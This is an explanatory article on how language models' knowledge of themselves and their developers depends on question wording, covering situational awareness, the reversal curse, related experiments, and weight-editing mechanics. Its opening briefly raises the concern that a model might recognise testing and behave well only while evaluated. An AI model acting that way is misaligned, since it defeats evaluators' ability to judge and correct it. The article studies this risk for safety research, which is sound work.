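# Why a language model's knowledge about itself and its developer depends on how it is asked

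## What does it mean for a model to know a fact about itself?

Situational awareness is a large language model's knowledge of what it is, how its developer made it and what stage or setting it is in, together with its recognition that these facts apply to it. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask them who made them, when their training ended and whether anyone is testing them, and usually get a fluent reply. Safety researchers are also interested in such questions because developers test a model before release, and a model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave well in the test and differently afterwards. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, gave that risk as their reason for trying to forecast when situational awareness would appear.

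Wording complicates any measurement of what a model knows about itself. A model can hold a fact in a form that leads it to answer one question correctly and a logically equivalent question incorrectly. Knowing roughly where a model's facts come from helps explain how this could happen with a fact about the model itself.

### Where a model's facts come from

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. During pretraining, the long first phase of its training, the model processes an enormous quantity of web pages, papers and code, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The model learns that Paris is the capital of France because this helps it predict sentences about Paris, not because anyone entered the fact.

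The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continued with George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, to John McCain and to the calendar for 2009. Little in a base model's training would lead it to use "I" for a single speaker. The documents it learned from contain a vast number of people saying "I", and as Berglund and colleagues point out, it was trained to predict those documents, not to say true things about itself.

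Finetuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Developers use it to turn the base model into an assistant and reward it for describing itself correctly. According to Lambert, the first step, instruction tuning, uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, but developers usually leave the user's words out of the calculation, so the model learns to produce answers, not questions. Suppose a developer adds a thousand examples in which a user asks "Who made you?" and the assistant gives the company's name. These examples train the model to go from the question to the name, but they don't directly train it to go in the other direction.

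These examples are written as conversations. A chat template is the fixed format that turns a conversation into one string of tokens, using special markers to open and close each message and label its role as system, user or assistant. The system message, or system prompt, comes first and holds text that the user normally does not see, such as the date or instructions about tone. The string ends with the marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there. So when a user writes "you", the word refers to whatever fills the assistant role, and only training or the system prompt can connect that role with a named product.

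Many models lack even a very simple version of the connection. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in an assistant, a user or a system message and asked 25 models who had written it. Seven recognised the assistant message as their own by a fairly lenient standard, which required them to answer "you" at least ten percentage points more often for it than for the others. Yet thirteen of the 25 represented assistant messages in a distinctive way internally, so six had information about the difference that they did not use when asked. This is a clear example of a model failing to use information it has, although the test concerns authorship within a conversation and not a model's name or maker.

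### Facts with two ends

Researchers commonly write a fact as a triple of entity, relation and entity. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "Paris is the capital city of France", which becomes (Paris, capital city of, France). *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) notes that both theorists and experimenters use this form.

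One example of a fact about an AI system is "Pangolin was made by Latent AI", in which Pangolin and Latent AI are the entities and "was made by" is the relation. Berglund and colleagues invented both the company and the chatbot, which answers all questions in German. Because no model has read about Pangolin before the experimenter supplies the text, the experimenter controls every sentence from which the model could learn the fact, including the word order.

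A person who knows that Latent AI made Pangolin can say both who made Pangolin and what Latent AI made, regardless of the order in which they learned the names. But a model learns the fact from a sentence in which one name comes before the other. A forward query gives the name that came first in training and asks for the second, while a reverse query gives the second and asks for the first. Models trained on "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B, which researchers call the reversal curse.

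The fact about German has another complication because it describes behavior. A model might state that Pangolin answers in German, which is declarative knowledge, or answer in German itself, which is procedural knowledge. Having one kind of knowledge does not guarantee having the other.

### Brad Pitt reads the newspaper

Nothing so far makes a fact about Pangolin a fact about oneself. Berglund and colleagues build that step into their definition, under which a model is situationally aware if it meets three conditions:

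1. It knows in technical detail how developers train, test, evaluate and deploy models like itself, about as well as a human engineer in the field.
2. It can recognise which of these stages it is in at the moment, wherever the stages differ enough for anyone to tell.
3. It holds all this as self-locating knowledge.

Self-locating knowledge means knowing that a fact about a named or described thing is about oneself. Berglund and colleagues illustrate it with a story in which Brad Pitt wakes up with extreme amnesia and reads a newspaper article about the actor Brad Pitt. If the article mentions that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness, he will know this fact but won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be this Brad Pitt.

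The idea is older than language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) begins with the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket to warn the shopper with the torn sack, then realised that he was that shopper. He had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and looked at his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Perry argued that no description can replace "I" in that belief, because for any description, he could have believed that it fit the messy shopper and still kept walking. Even his own name would not be enough, since he might have forgotten that he was John Perry. The encyclopedia entry compares the missing belief to the "you are here" arrow on a map, which adding more streets does not supply.

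A model could be in the same position. It could be Pangolin and have read everything ever written about Pangolin, yet still reply in English because nothing connects those documents with the system now writing. Even a confident "I am Pangolin" would not settle whether the model knows this about itself. *Scheming AIs* (2023) raises this doubt about GPT-4, an OpenAI model whose training led it to say "I'm GPT-4". The model might hold this as information about itself within its picture of the world, or it might have memorised the sentence as the thing to say when someone asks.

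We can find out whether a model knows a fact about itself by looking at what else it does. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes situational awareness as the skill of picking out which general knowledge bears on the model itself and its present context, then using it to choose actions. The paper adds that this skill can be tested through behaviour and is unrelated to awareness as philosophers and psychologists use the word. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues thought that base models at the level of GPT-3 could neither recognise their stage of development nor locate themselves, and that chat systems such as GPT-4 seemed much better. That assessment is three years old and is weak evidence about current systems.

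Their paper also proposes a strict test of knowledge, though they have little confidence in it as a formalisation. Under this test, a model knows a proposition only if it answers "yes" to every possible wording of the question of whether the proposition is true. (One could also require it to reject the negation, which would catch a model that says "yes" to everything.) The test demands consistency across paraphrases but, oddly, doesn't require the model to recall one part of a fact from another. A yes-or-no question about whether Latent AI made Pangolin has to mention both names, so a model could pass every such question and still be unable to produce "Pangolin" when given only "Latent AI".

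### Self-knowledge, self-location and introspection

Most AI researchers use "self-knowledge" broadly, to mean a system's knowledge of facts about itself. Philosophers use the term more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), it usually means knowledge of one's own mental states, such as what one believes or wants, so knowing the name of one's manufacturer would not count.

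Self-location is the connection between that stock of facts and "I". Introspection, by contrast, is a report about oneself that depends on one's present internal state and not only on stored facts or public evidence. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own mind that nobody else has. The closest equivalent in a language model is an ability to predict its own behaviour better than other models can, even after those models have trained on records of that behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Binder and colleagues found evidence of this ability.

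A model can have one of these without the others. Pangolin might recite its own specifications without recognizing that they describe it, which would be self-knowledge without self-location. It might know that it is Pangolin, because its system prompt gives the name, but know nothing else about itself. Or it might report accurately how sure it is of an answer, which takes some introspection, without knowing its name. Introspection probably doesn't help much with names and makers. The way a network processes a question about the weather need not reveal which company trained it, so that information has to come from training text or the prompt.

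### Learned facts and facts in the prompt

If the system prompt includes "You are Pangolin, you come from Latent AI and you answer in German", the model can answer most questions about itself by reading the prompt. This is in-context use of a fact, because the fact is in the text the model is processing. In out-of-context reasoning, the model uses facts that it learned in training and that are not stated in the prompt, without writing out intermediate steps.

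Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, illustrates out-of-context reasoning with the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that replies "Camilo José Cela" at once has presumably joined two facts internally, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year. If it first writes down the year and then looks for the laureate, the reasoning is in-context. Answering such a question, which Evans calls 2-hop, requires joining two separately learned facts through an item the question does not mention, in this case the year. Evans acknowledges that other authors draw the boundaries of out-of-context reasoning differently.

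The distinction matters for testing because the output may look the same either way. Berglund and colleagues describe three ways a model could produce the same German sentence about the weather. The prompt may tell it to answer in German. The finetuning data may have contained this exact question and answer, so that the model repeats the answer from memory. Or the model may have learned from one document that Latent AI makes Pangolin and from another that Pangolin answers in German, and may combine the two when the prompt asks how Latent AI's assistant would reply. Only the last is out-of-context reasoning, and a tester can identify it only by knowing what was in the prompt and the training data. Outsiders who test a commercial model seldom know all of that, and Evans admits that even researchers in the field are often unsure whether a model reasoned or remembered.

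### Six ways to ask about Pangolin

Suppose the model being tested really is Pangolin, its training text included the sentences "Pangolin was made by Latent AI" and "Pangolin answers in German", and its system prompt is empty. An examiner could test for these facts in the following ways.

| Way of asking | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| From name to fact | "Which language does Pangolin answer in?" | German |
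| From fact to name | "Which chatbot answers everything in German?" | Pangolin |
| From developer to model | "Which chatbot did Latent AI make?" | Pangolin |
| From "you" to fact | "Who made you?" | Latent AI |
| From observed behaviour to name | The examiner shows some German replies to English questions and asks which chatbot wrote them | Pangolin |
| By action | "What's the weather like today?" | A reply in German |

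With these training sentences, the question from name to fact is a forward query, while the questions from fact to name and from developer to model are reverse queries. These directions depend on how the sentences happen to be worded. If the company's announcements had all read "Latent AI released Pangolin", the question from developer to model would be a forward query. The question "Who made you?" contains no name, so a model can answer it only through self-location or a memorised reply. Identifying a chatbot from samples of its behaviour takes an extra step, because the model must find a description that fits the samples before it can recall the name.

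The weather question, unlike the others, is not about Pangolin, and a model that can state every fact in the table may still answer it in English. Conversely, a model finetuned on thousands of German conversations might reply in German but be unable to say anything about its own language policy. Some tests of how a model acts also don't show whether it applies a fact to itself. In the Pangolin experiments, the prompt specified whose reply to give, either by name or by a description such as "the company's assistant". A correct reply therefore showed that the model could act on a description of some system, but not that it took itself to be that system.

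Whether a model's success on one row of the table predicts success on the others is an open empirical question. A person who knows they work at Latent AI can nearly always answer whether the question starts from them or from the company, with or without the word "you". For models, there is reason for doubt even with much simpler material. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested relations such as "equal to" and "less than", with the basic statements supplied only in training. The models mostly did better than chance but did not reason consistently, though trying several phrasings could extract the right answer. If self-knowledge behaves the same way, a correct reply to "Who made you?" is evidence only about that question and perhaps a few similar ones, and a wrong reply does not prove that the model lacks the fact.

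## Does a model that learns "A is B" also learn "B is A"?

A model usually can't produce A from B without help if its training text stated the fact only as "A is B". Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland came across this failure in 2023 while working on *Taken out of context*, the study of situational awareness that introduced Pangolin. The project was about out-of-context reasoning, and reversing a fact is such a simple inference that few people would have thought to test it. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) then named the failure and examined it in three experiments.

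"The Reversal Curse" opens with the example "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space". A model trained on this sentence may learn to say who Tereshkova was, yet be unable to say who the first woman in space was. The paper's strict claim is that training on "*n* is *d*", where *n* is a name and *d* is a description, teaches the model nothing about the reverse direction. If *r* is a name picked at random, then P(*n* | *d*), the probability the model gives to the right name after reading the description, is no higher than P(*r* | *d*). By contrast, a person who can't recall a name will often still find it more familiar than the alternatives.

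Berglund and colleagues argue from patterns in text that a good learner would reverse facts. People who write "A is B" often write "B is A" as well, sometimes a sentence later, so a good learner would raise the probability of the second after seeing the first. They don't rely on logic alone, because a language model learns to predict what people write and might not state a conclusion even if it had drawn it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B does not always give a valid reversal. "Latent AI makes Pangolin" implies that Pangolin was made by Latent AI, not that Pangolin makes Latent AI, so a fair test should include only reversals that follow from the original statement.

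### Daphne Barrington and Uriah Hawthorne

In the first experiment, researchers finetuned GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, on facts about fictional celebrities. GPT-4 invented the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random. Thirty people always appeared with the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"). Another thirty always appeared with the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). For a third group, separate documents gave the fact in each order. The researchers included this group to show the model that such facts can be stated in either order, and did not test the model on it. Each fact appeared in thirty paraphrases that kept its order. After finetuning, the researchers asked the model about the first two groups in wordings it had not seen.

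| Order in training | Accuracy, question in the same order | Accuracy, question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These scores are from the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The 50.0% is low partly because the scoring required an exact match, which is harder with a long description than with a name. The exact-match requirement can't explain the 0.0% beside it, because the correct answer there was just a name.

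The experimenters also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random one. They trained four sizes of GPT-3 three times each, and none of the twelve models showed a statistically significant difference. In eleven of them, the correct name was, on average, slightly less probable than the random one. The experimenters also tried other training settings, a dataset of 40,000 documents, a different finetuning method and Meta's Llama-1, but none of these changes helped. They acknowledge that these failures don't prove that every training setup would fail.

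A model might fail because it has never had to produce such odd names as answers. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), which uses the same celebrities, rules out this explanation by adding a training step in which the model outputs random names from the list. The original comparison had already addressed much of this concern, because its random names came from the same finetuning data and should have been just as hard to produce.

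The third experiment found the same failure when models had to follow instructions rather than state facts. One version of the data had instructions of the form "Answer <question> with <answer>", and the other "Answer with <answer> when you see <question>". Each version contained 1,100 question-and-answer pairs. For 1,000 of them, the data also included the question followed by its answer, as an example of following the instruction. The models were then tested on the remaining 100. Llama-1 models of three sizes answered correctly more than 80% of the time when the instruction put the question first, but less than 7% of the time when it put the answer first, a rate Berglund and colleagues attributed to chance.

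### Tom Cruise's mother

The best-known result comes from the second experiment, which used real people and no finetuning. The experimenters asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It named the parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 child-parent pairs. When given the parent's name and asked for a child, it succeeded for 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success. GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother was Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was Tom Cruise.

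This evidence is much weaker than that from the invented celebrities, and Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from it tentative. The explanation assumes that texts tend to mention the celebrity before the parent. That is plausible, but the experimenters could not check it because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on. GPT-4 may also have declined to answer. OpenAI may have trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals, which could affect a question about an obscure parent more than one about a film star, and the prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know". To avoid the refusals, the experimenters ran the test on Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, and these too were much better at naming parents than children. The Llama-1 results reduce the concern about refusals but do not resolve the uncertainty about the training data.

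The two percentages also have different bases. The list contained only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so the 33% is a share of those pairs and excludes any fact it could recall only from parent to child. The experimenters also warn that a slightly different prompt might have raised the scores. The experiment suggests that the problem affects ordinary knowledge, but I would not rely much on the size of the gap.

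### A hundred thousand biographies

Models learn most of what they know in pretraining, rather than from finetuning on a few thousand short documents. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) independently found the same failure in models they trained from scratch. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a biography that began with the person's name and included their date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then trained the models on reverse questions about half of these people, such as who was born on a given day in Princeton, and tested them on the other half. The models still failed, even though they had seen tens of thousands of examples of the kind of answer required.

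Accuracy on the other half was close to zero, even on the easiest version, which supplied all six facts and asked only for a first name. Training on five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences shuffled and the full name at the start of each one, made no difference, and neither did using larger models or fifty times as many people. The model had learned the facts, since with five shuffled biographies per person it correctly answered more than 96% of questions that gave a name and asked for a fact. Scores on the reverse questions rose only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies so that some facts came before the name, and they note that the search is then no longer in reverse.

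Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. They offer this only as an illustration because GPT-4's training data are unknown. They note that human recall is also generally worse in the backward direction, though they know of no human effect as stark as theirs. GPT-4 could produce the preceding verse of the Bible by writing down the number of the given verse, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number. This method works because web pages print verse numbers both before and after the text.

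### Zorald Pfaff, president of Astrobia

A third line of evidence comes from influence functions, which require no new training. An influence function estimates how much the probability of an output would change if one more text had been in the training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt was "The First President of the United States was" and the completion was "George Washington", the most influential texts consistently mentioned the office before Washington's name.

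A more careful test used an invented country and measured how much different training sentences influenced a model to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with "Zorald Pfaff". Sentences that gave the office first and the name second had high influence, even when heavily reworded. Sentences that began with Pfaff had much less. Deleting the office from one of these reversed sentences, so that little but the name remained, did not change its influence, so the sentence had only been making the string "Zorald Pfaff" more likely in general, without connecting it to the presidency. Translation followed the same pattern. Examples with English first and Mandarin second helped a model translate into Mandarin, and reversing their order cut their influence by at least a factor of ten.

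Influence functions approximate the effect of small changes to a finished model, and Grosse and colleagues accept that a model might learn to generalise across word orders through some process in full training that the approximation misses. Allen-Zhu and Li avoid this problem because they ran the full training. They used small models and artificial text, but the influence function study doesn't share that limitation. I find the agreement between such different methods more convincing than any single score.

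### Facts in the prompt and answers on a list

GPT-3 models can reverse a statement that is in the prompt, even though they fail to reverse one they learned in training. Berglund and colleagues put each statement about a celebrity into the prompt in one order and asked for it in the other. The models scored 100% in every case except one, where the smallest model scored 96.67%.

Showing the possible answers sometimes helps too. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, finetuned six chat models on the same invented celebrities, then compared their free answers with their answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives the lowest and highest score among the six models. Free answers are scored by how many of the correct words they contain, and guessing on the multiple-choice questions would score 25%.

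| Order in training | The question gives | Free answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | the name | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | the description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | the name | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |
| Description first | the description | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

The free-form answers show the reversal curse again. But when given options, models that had learned the name first could match a description to the right person. The bottom row is odd because those models could name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" when asked directly, but did no better than guessing when they had to pick his name from a list of four.

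Lin and colleagues propose that this happens because recall starts from names. They asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. Even when the question supplied a description, the fact had a name as its subject at least 70% of the time. For questions about real celebrities, put to chat models with no extra finetuning, the figure was at least 90%. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". When given a list of options, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it and chose Pendleton.

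On this account, a model trained on documents that put the name before the description can take each name on the list, recall its description and check whether it fits the question. A model trained on the reverse order can't recall the description from the name, and it apparently doesn't start from the description in the question and recall the name, though that would have worked. Names and descriptions occurred together equally often in both sets of training documents, so if the model were just picking the option it had seen near the description, it should succeed in both cases.

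Lin and colleagues conclude that the models do understand that A and B are the same person and merely have trouble with backward recall. The claim about recall seems right to me, but the claim about understanding doesn't follow. If their account is correct, the successful models started from each name in the list of options and recalled its description, in the same direction as in training. They never had to recall a name from a description, which they could not do.

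### Models of 2025 and 2026

GPT-3, Llama-1 and the 2023 version of GPT-4 are older models, and their scores are not a reliable guide to current systems. Researchers still treat the problem as open, though. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2026) presents it as a basic failure of generalisation in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A forward query gives the item that the Wikipedia text names first and asks for the second, and a reverse query does the opposite. For example, one article names the band Love and Money before Bobby Paterson, the bassist who helped to form it, so asking for the bassist is a forward query and asking for the band is a reverse one.

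Twelve of the thirteen models did worse on reverse queries when they had to answer immediately. Among facts it could complete when given the original passage, GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of forward queries and 74% of reverse ones. This gap is much smaller than 50% against zero, but the two results are compatible because a fact on Wikipedia has usually appeared in many other places, some of which will have stated it in the reverse order. The nine-point gap therefore probably understates the effect for facts that appeared in only one order in the training data.

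Letting GPT-5 think, or generate intermediate text before answering, cut its gap from nine points to two. The gap did not shrink for Google's small Gemma 3 models, which were not specially trained to think and were only prompted to reason step by step. An answer after thinking no longer counts as out-of-context reasoning. The model might list a few candidates and check each in the forward direction, or reach the answer by another indirect route, as with the Bible verses. Calderon and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that thinking helps the model retrieve a fact it already holds. They found that thinking let models recall 40 to 65% of the facts they held but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of those they did not seem to hold.

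They also found that reverse questions were no harder than forward ones in multiple choice, and inferred that the models have the association in both directions but can't retrieve it. But, as before, a list of options lets a model start from the item that came first in training, so it could succeed with an association that runs only one way.

### "Latent AI makes Pangolin"

Suppose a model's training text says in many different ways that Latent AI makes Pangolin, always naming the company first. Going by the experiments, the model should be able to answer "What does Latent AI make?" but fail on "Who makes Pangolin?" unless it can reason first or is given options to choose from.

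Changing the verb should not matter if the order stays the same. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented families to separate the effect of word order from the meaning of relations. A model that had read only "A is the father of B" could learn to answer "Who is the son of A?", which changes the relation but still starts from A. In the best case, it answered correctly more than 95% of the time. Models did far worse on questions that started from B. The same happened with friendship, which has no inverse to misunderstand because the relation is identical in both directions. So "Which chatbot was made by Latent AI?" should be easy for our model despite the inverted verb, because the question still starts from the company.

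Applying these results to self-knowledge is a prediction, because the experiments asked about celebrities, bands, made-up families and a president of Astrobia, and never asked a model about itself. Even if Pangolin can identify itself as Pangolin, it should have trouble answering "Who made you?", because the step from Pangolin to Latent AI runs in the untrained direction. Finetuning on that question would avoid this problem, but answers to questions that start from the company would still depend on what other text the model was trained on.

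Unlike Latent AI, real companies have names that appear next to their products' names in an enormous number of documents, in both orders. Berglund and colleagues expected such repetition to hide the reversal curse for well-known facts. The curse should therefore affect a famous model that has been on the market for years less than a new one, whose pretraining text mostly dates from before anyone outside the company had heard its name. Even a wrong answer from a new model might not be caused by the reversal curse, because models also show identity confusion and claim to come from another developer. None of this applies when the system prompt states who developed the model.

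## How are facts stored so that direction matters?

A language model stores facts in numbers that training has adjusted to predict the next token. It has no equivalent of a database row that holds both Latent AI and Pangolin and can be found from either name. A model with just two vectors per name can show why learning to get from the company to the chatbot doesn't necessarily help it get from the chatbot to the company.

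### One training step, worked out

Give each name an input vector u, which the model uses when the name is in the text it is reading, and an output vector v, which it uses when the name is a candidate for what comes next. The score of b after a is the dot product of the two relevant vectors (multiply the matching numbers and add the results):

score(b | a) = v(b) · u(a)

To get a probability, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total over all candidates w:

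p(b | a) = exp(v(b) · u(a)) / Σ exp(v(w) · u(a))

Training on a sentence in which b follows a reduces the loss, −log p(b | a), which is zero when the model is certain of b. Gradient descent moves every vector a little way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, differentiating the loss gives these changes:

- v(b) changes by η (1 − p(b | a)) u(a).
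- v(w), for every other candidate w, changes by −η p(w | a) u(a).
- u(a) changes by η (v(b) − m), where m is the average of the candidates' output vectors, weighted by their probabilities.

The right answer's output vector and u(a) move towards each other, and the wrong answers' output vectors move away from u(a). The other input vectors don't appear in the loss, so they don't move.

Suppose the training sentence is "Latent AI makes Pangolin" and the only other candidate is Heron, another invented chatbot. For the reverse query, which starts from Pangolin and asks for its maker, the candidates are Latent AI and an invented rival, Northgate. All the scores start at zero, so the model gives each candidate 50%. With a learning rate of 1, which is far larger than a real one, a single step has this effect:

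| Vector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| u(Latent AI) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| v(Pangolin) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| v(Heron) | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −1) |
| u(Pangolin) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| v(Latent AI) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| v(Northgate) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

After Latent AI, Pangolin scores 1.5 and Heron −1.5, which gives Pangolin a probability of 95%. After Pangolin, Latent AI and Northgate still score zero, so each has a probability of 50%. The step changed one of Latent AI's two vectors, but the reverse query uses the other.

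A real model chooses from its whole vocabulary, so "Latent AI" would be one of the wrong candidates and its output vector would move slightly. But it would move by the same amount if the sentence had named any other chatbot, so the movement carries no information about Pangolin. Real text also continues after "Pangolin", which moves u(Pangolin) towards whatever comes next. This doesn't help the model recall the company named earlier.

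The score would be symmetric if each name had a single vector for both roles, because a dot product is the same in either order. The probabilities could still differ, since each answer has its own competitors. Many models do use one table of token vectors for input and output, but they have many layers of computation in between. If a single matrix M stood for those layers, the score would be x(b) · M x(a). This would equal the reverse score for every pair only if M were symmetric, with each entry equal to its mirror image across the diagonal. Next-token training doesn't require M to be symmetric, and for most sentences symmetry would be undesirable. A model that treated both orders alike would learn "tall is John" from "John is tall", as Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*.

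### From two vectors to 24 layers

Zhu, Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for a model in which the token vectors stay fixed and only a matrix Θ is trained. The score of token y after token x is xᵀΘy. If each token vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the score of token j after token i is the entry Θᵢⱼ, while the reverse score is a different entry, Θⱼᵢ. Training on i followed by j raises Θᵢⱼ without changing Θⱼᵢ. With random vectors, a training step also changes the reverse score, by an amount proportional to x · y. This amount is close to zero because two random vectors with many dimensions are almost at right angles.

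Their training data gives the model a fair chance to learn that the two orders go together. It contains every pair but one in both orders, and the last pair in one order only. They prove that, with high probability, the loss on the missing order satisfies

reverse loss now / reverse loss at the start ≥ (training loss now / training loss at the start)^ε

where ε can be as close to zero as one likes if the vectors have enough dimensions. With ε = 0.01, for instance, training could cut its own loss to a thousandth of the starting value and the reverse loss would still be at least 93% of what it was. For a one-layer transformer they prove that the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained order and never rises above a uniform guess in the other.

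They then trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one order. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than a uniform guess on the sentences left out of training. The effective weights from one name to the other were large for every order in the training data and close to zero for the missing orders.

The proofs assume that each entity is a single token and that its vector has almost nothing in common with any other, which isn't true of real models. Under those assumptions, learning one pair has little effect on the next, so the model can hardly learn to reverse facts in general.

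### Keys that open in one direction

Each transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposes that the feed-forward part works as a memory. Its first matrix contains many key vectors, and the layer compares its input with each one. Its second matrix contains a value vector for each key, and the output is the sum of the values, weighted by how well their keys match the input. On this proposal, a key corresponds to a pattern in the text so far, and its value to the tokens likely to follow.

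This kind of memory works in one direction because the layer compares its input with keys, not values. If "Latent AI makes" matches a key whose value raises the probability of "Pangolin", reading "Pangolin" later does not retrieve that key. *DiffER* (2026) describes this as the mechanical cause of the reversal curse.

One way to test the idea is model editing, which changes a single fact by altering a few of the model's weights. The best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes its steps. ROME treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, as the memory. It takes the activity that reaches W at the last token of the subject's name as the key k, searches for a value v that would make the model give the new answer, and adds a small matrix Δ to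 W so that (W + Δ)k ≈ v.

The simplest Δ that does this is (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k). If another question produces the key k′, the edit changes the layer's output by (v − Wk) times (k · k′)/(k · k). ROME's formula also uses statistics from other subjects, but the principle is the same. The edit has nearly its full effect on a paraphrase that produces nearly the same key, and no effect on a question whose key is at right angles to k. The reverse question starts from a different name, so there is no particular reason for its key to resemble k.

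Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, tested whether editing a fact into a model in one direction also works in reverse. One of their examples is close to the question of who makes a chatbot. They edit in the claim that Apple developed Windows, then ask the model which company developed Windows. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the editing method ROME succeeded 98.69% of the time in the edited direction and 0.24% in reverse. A newer method, AlphaEdit, scored 98.45% and 0.88%. ROME's results on Qwen 3 were nearly the same as on Llama 3. Putting the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt, without changing the weights, raised the reverse score on Llama 3 to 51.78%.

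Competition from old knowledge makes the reverse test harder, but it can't be the main reason why models fail it. The model already knows that Microsoft developed Windows, and the edit did not remove that fact, so Microsoft could remain the more probable answer even if the edit had strengthened the reverse association with Apple. But Xu and colleagues also measured the probability of the new answer, and most methods left it unchanged or lowered it.

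### An edit that does carry over

A model with one-way layers can still learn to reverse facts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten. The training text included all the relations for half the families, but for the other half it left out who was whose father or mother. A model could work this out from who was whose son, daughter, husband or wife. All 27 models learned the training text perfectly, but only models trained with strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's numbers small and discourages it from memorising each fact separately, could also fill in the missing parents. Some of the models trained this way did so with nearly perfect accuracy, while others still failed.

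In the successful models, a matrix M for each relation could predict who stood in that relation to whom, using the score sᵀMo for a subject s and an object o. Since sᵀMo equals oᵀMᵀs, flipping the matrix for "husband" over its diagonal should produce the matrix for "wife", and in the middle layers it did. The two-vector model above can't do this because its two vectors for a name are unrelated.

Kim and colleagues then changed who some of the women were married to by editing the second matrix of one feed-forward block. A model with the regular structure usually also changed its answers about the new husband's wife and the children's father, while a model without it almost never did. So whether an edit to a one-way memory carries over to related facts can depend on how the rest of the model represents people and relations. Kim and colleagues don't know whether large models trained on ordinary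 text contain anything similar.

### Lyon, Manila and "twin city"

A fact connects two entities through a relation. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*, compared changing a fact through one of its entities with changing it through its relation. For example, Lyon's twin city is Beirut, but an editor might want the model to say it is Manila. The entity-side edit trains the model to complete "What is the twin city of Lyon? It is" with Manila instead of Beirut. The relation-side edit makes "twin city" less likely after "The relation between Lyon and Beirut is" and more likely after "The relation between Lyon and Manila is". Both edits should leave the model with the same fact.

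They made such edits to two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, then asked both kinds of question after each kind of edit. For ROME on GPT-J, the table shows how often the edited version of the fact was more probable than the original, and by how many percentage points on average.

| Edit made through | Question asks for | Edited version ahead | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
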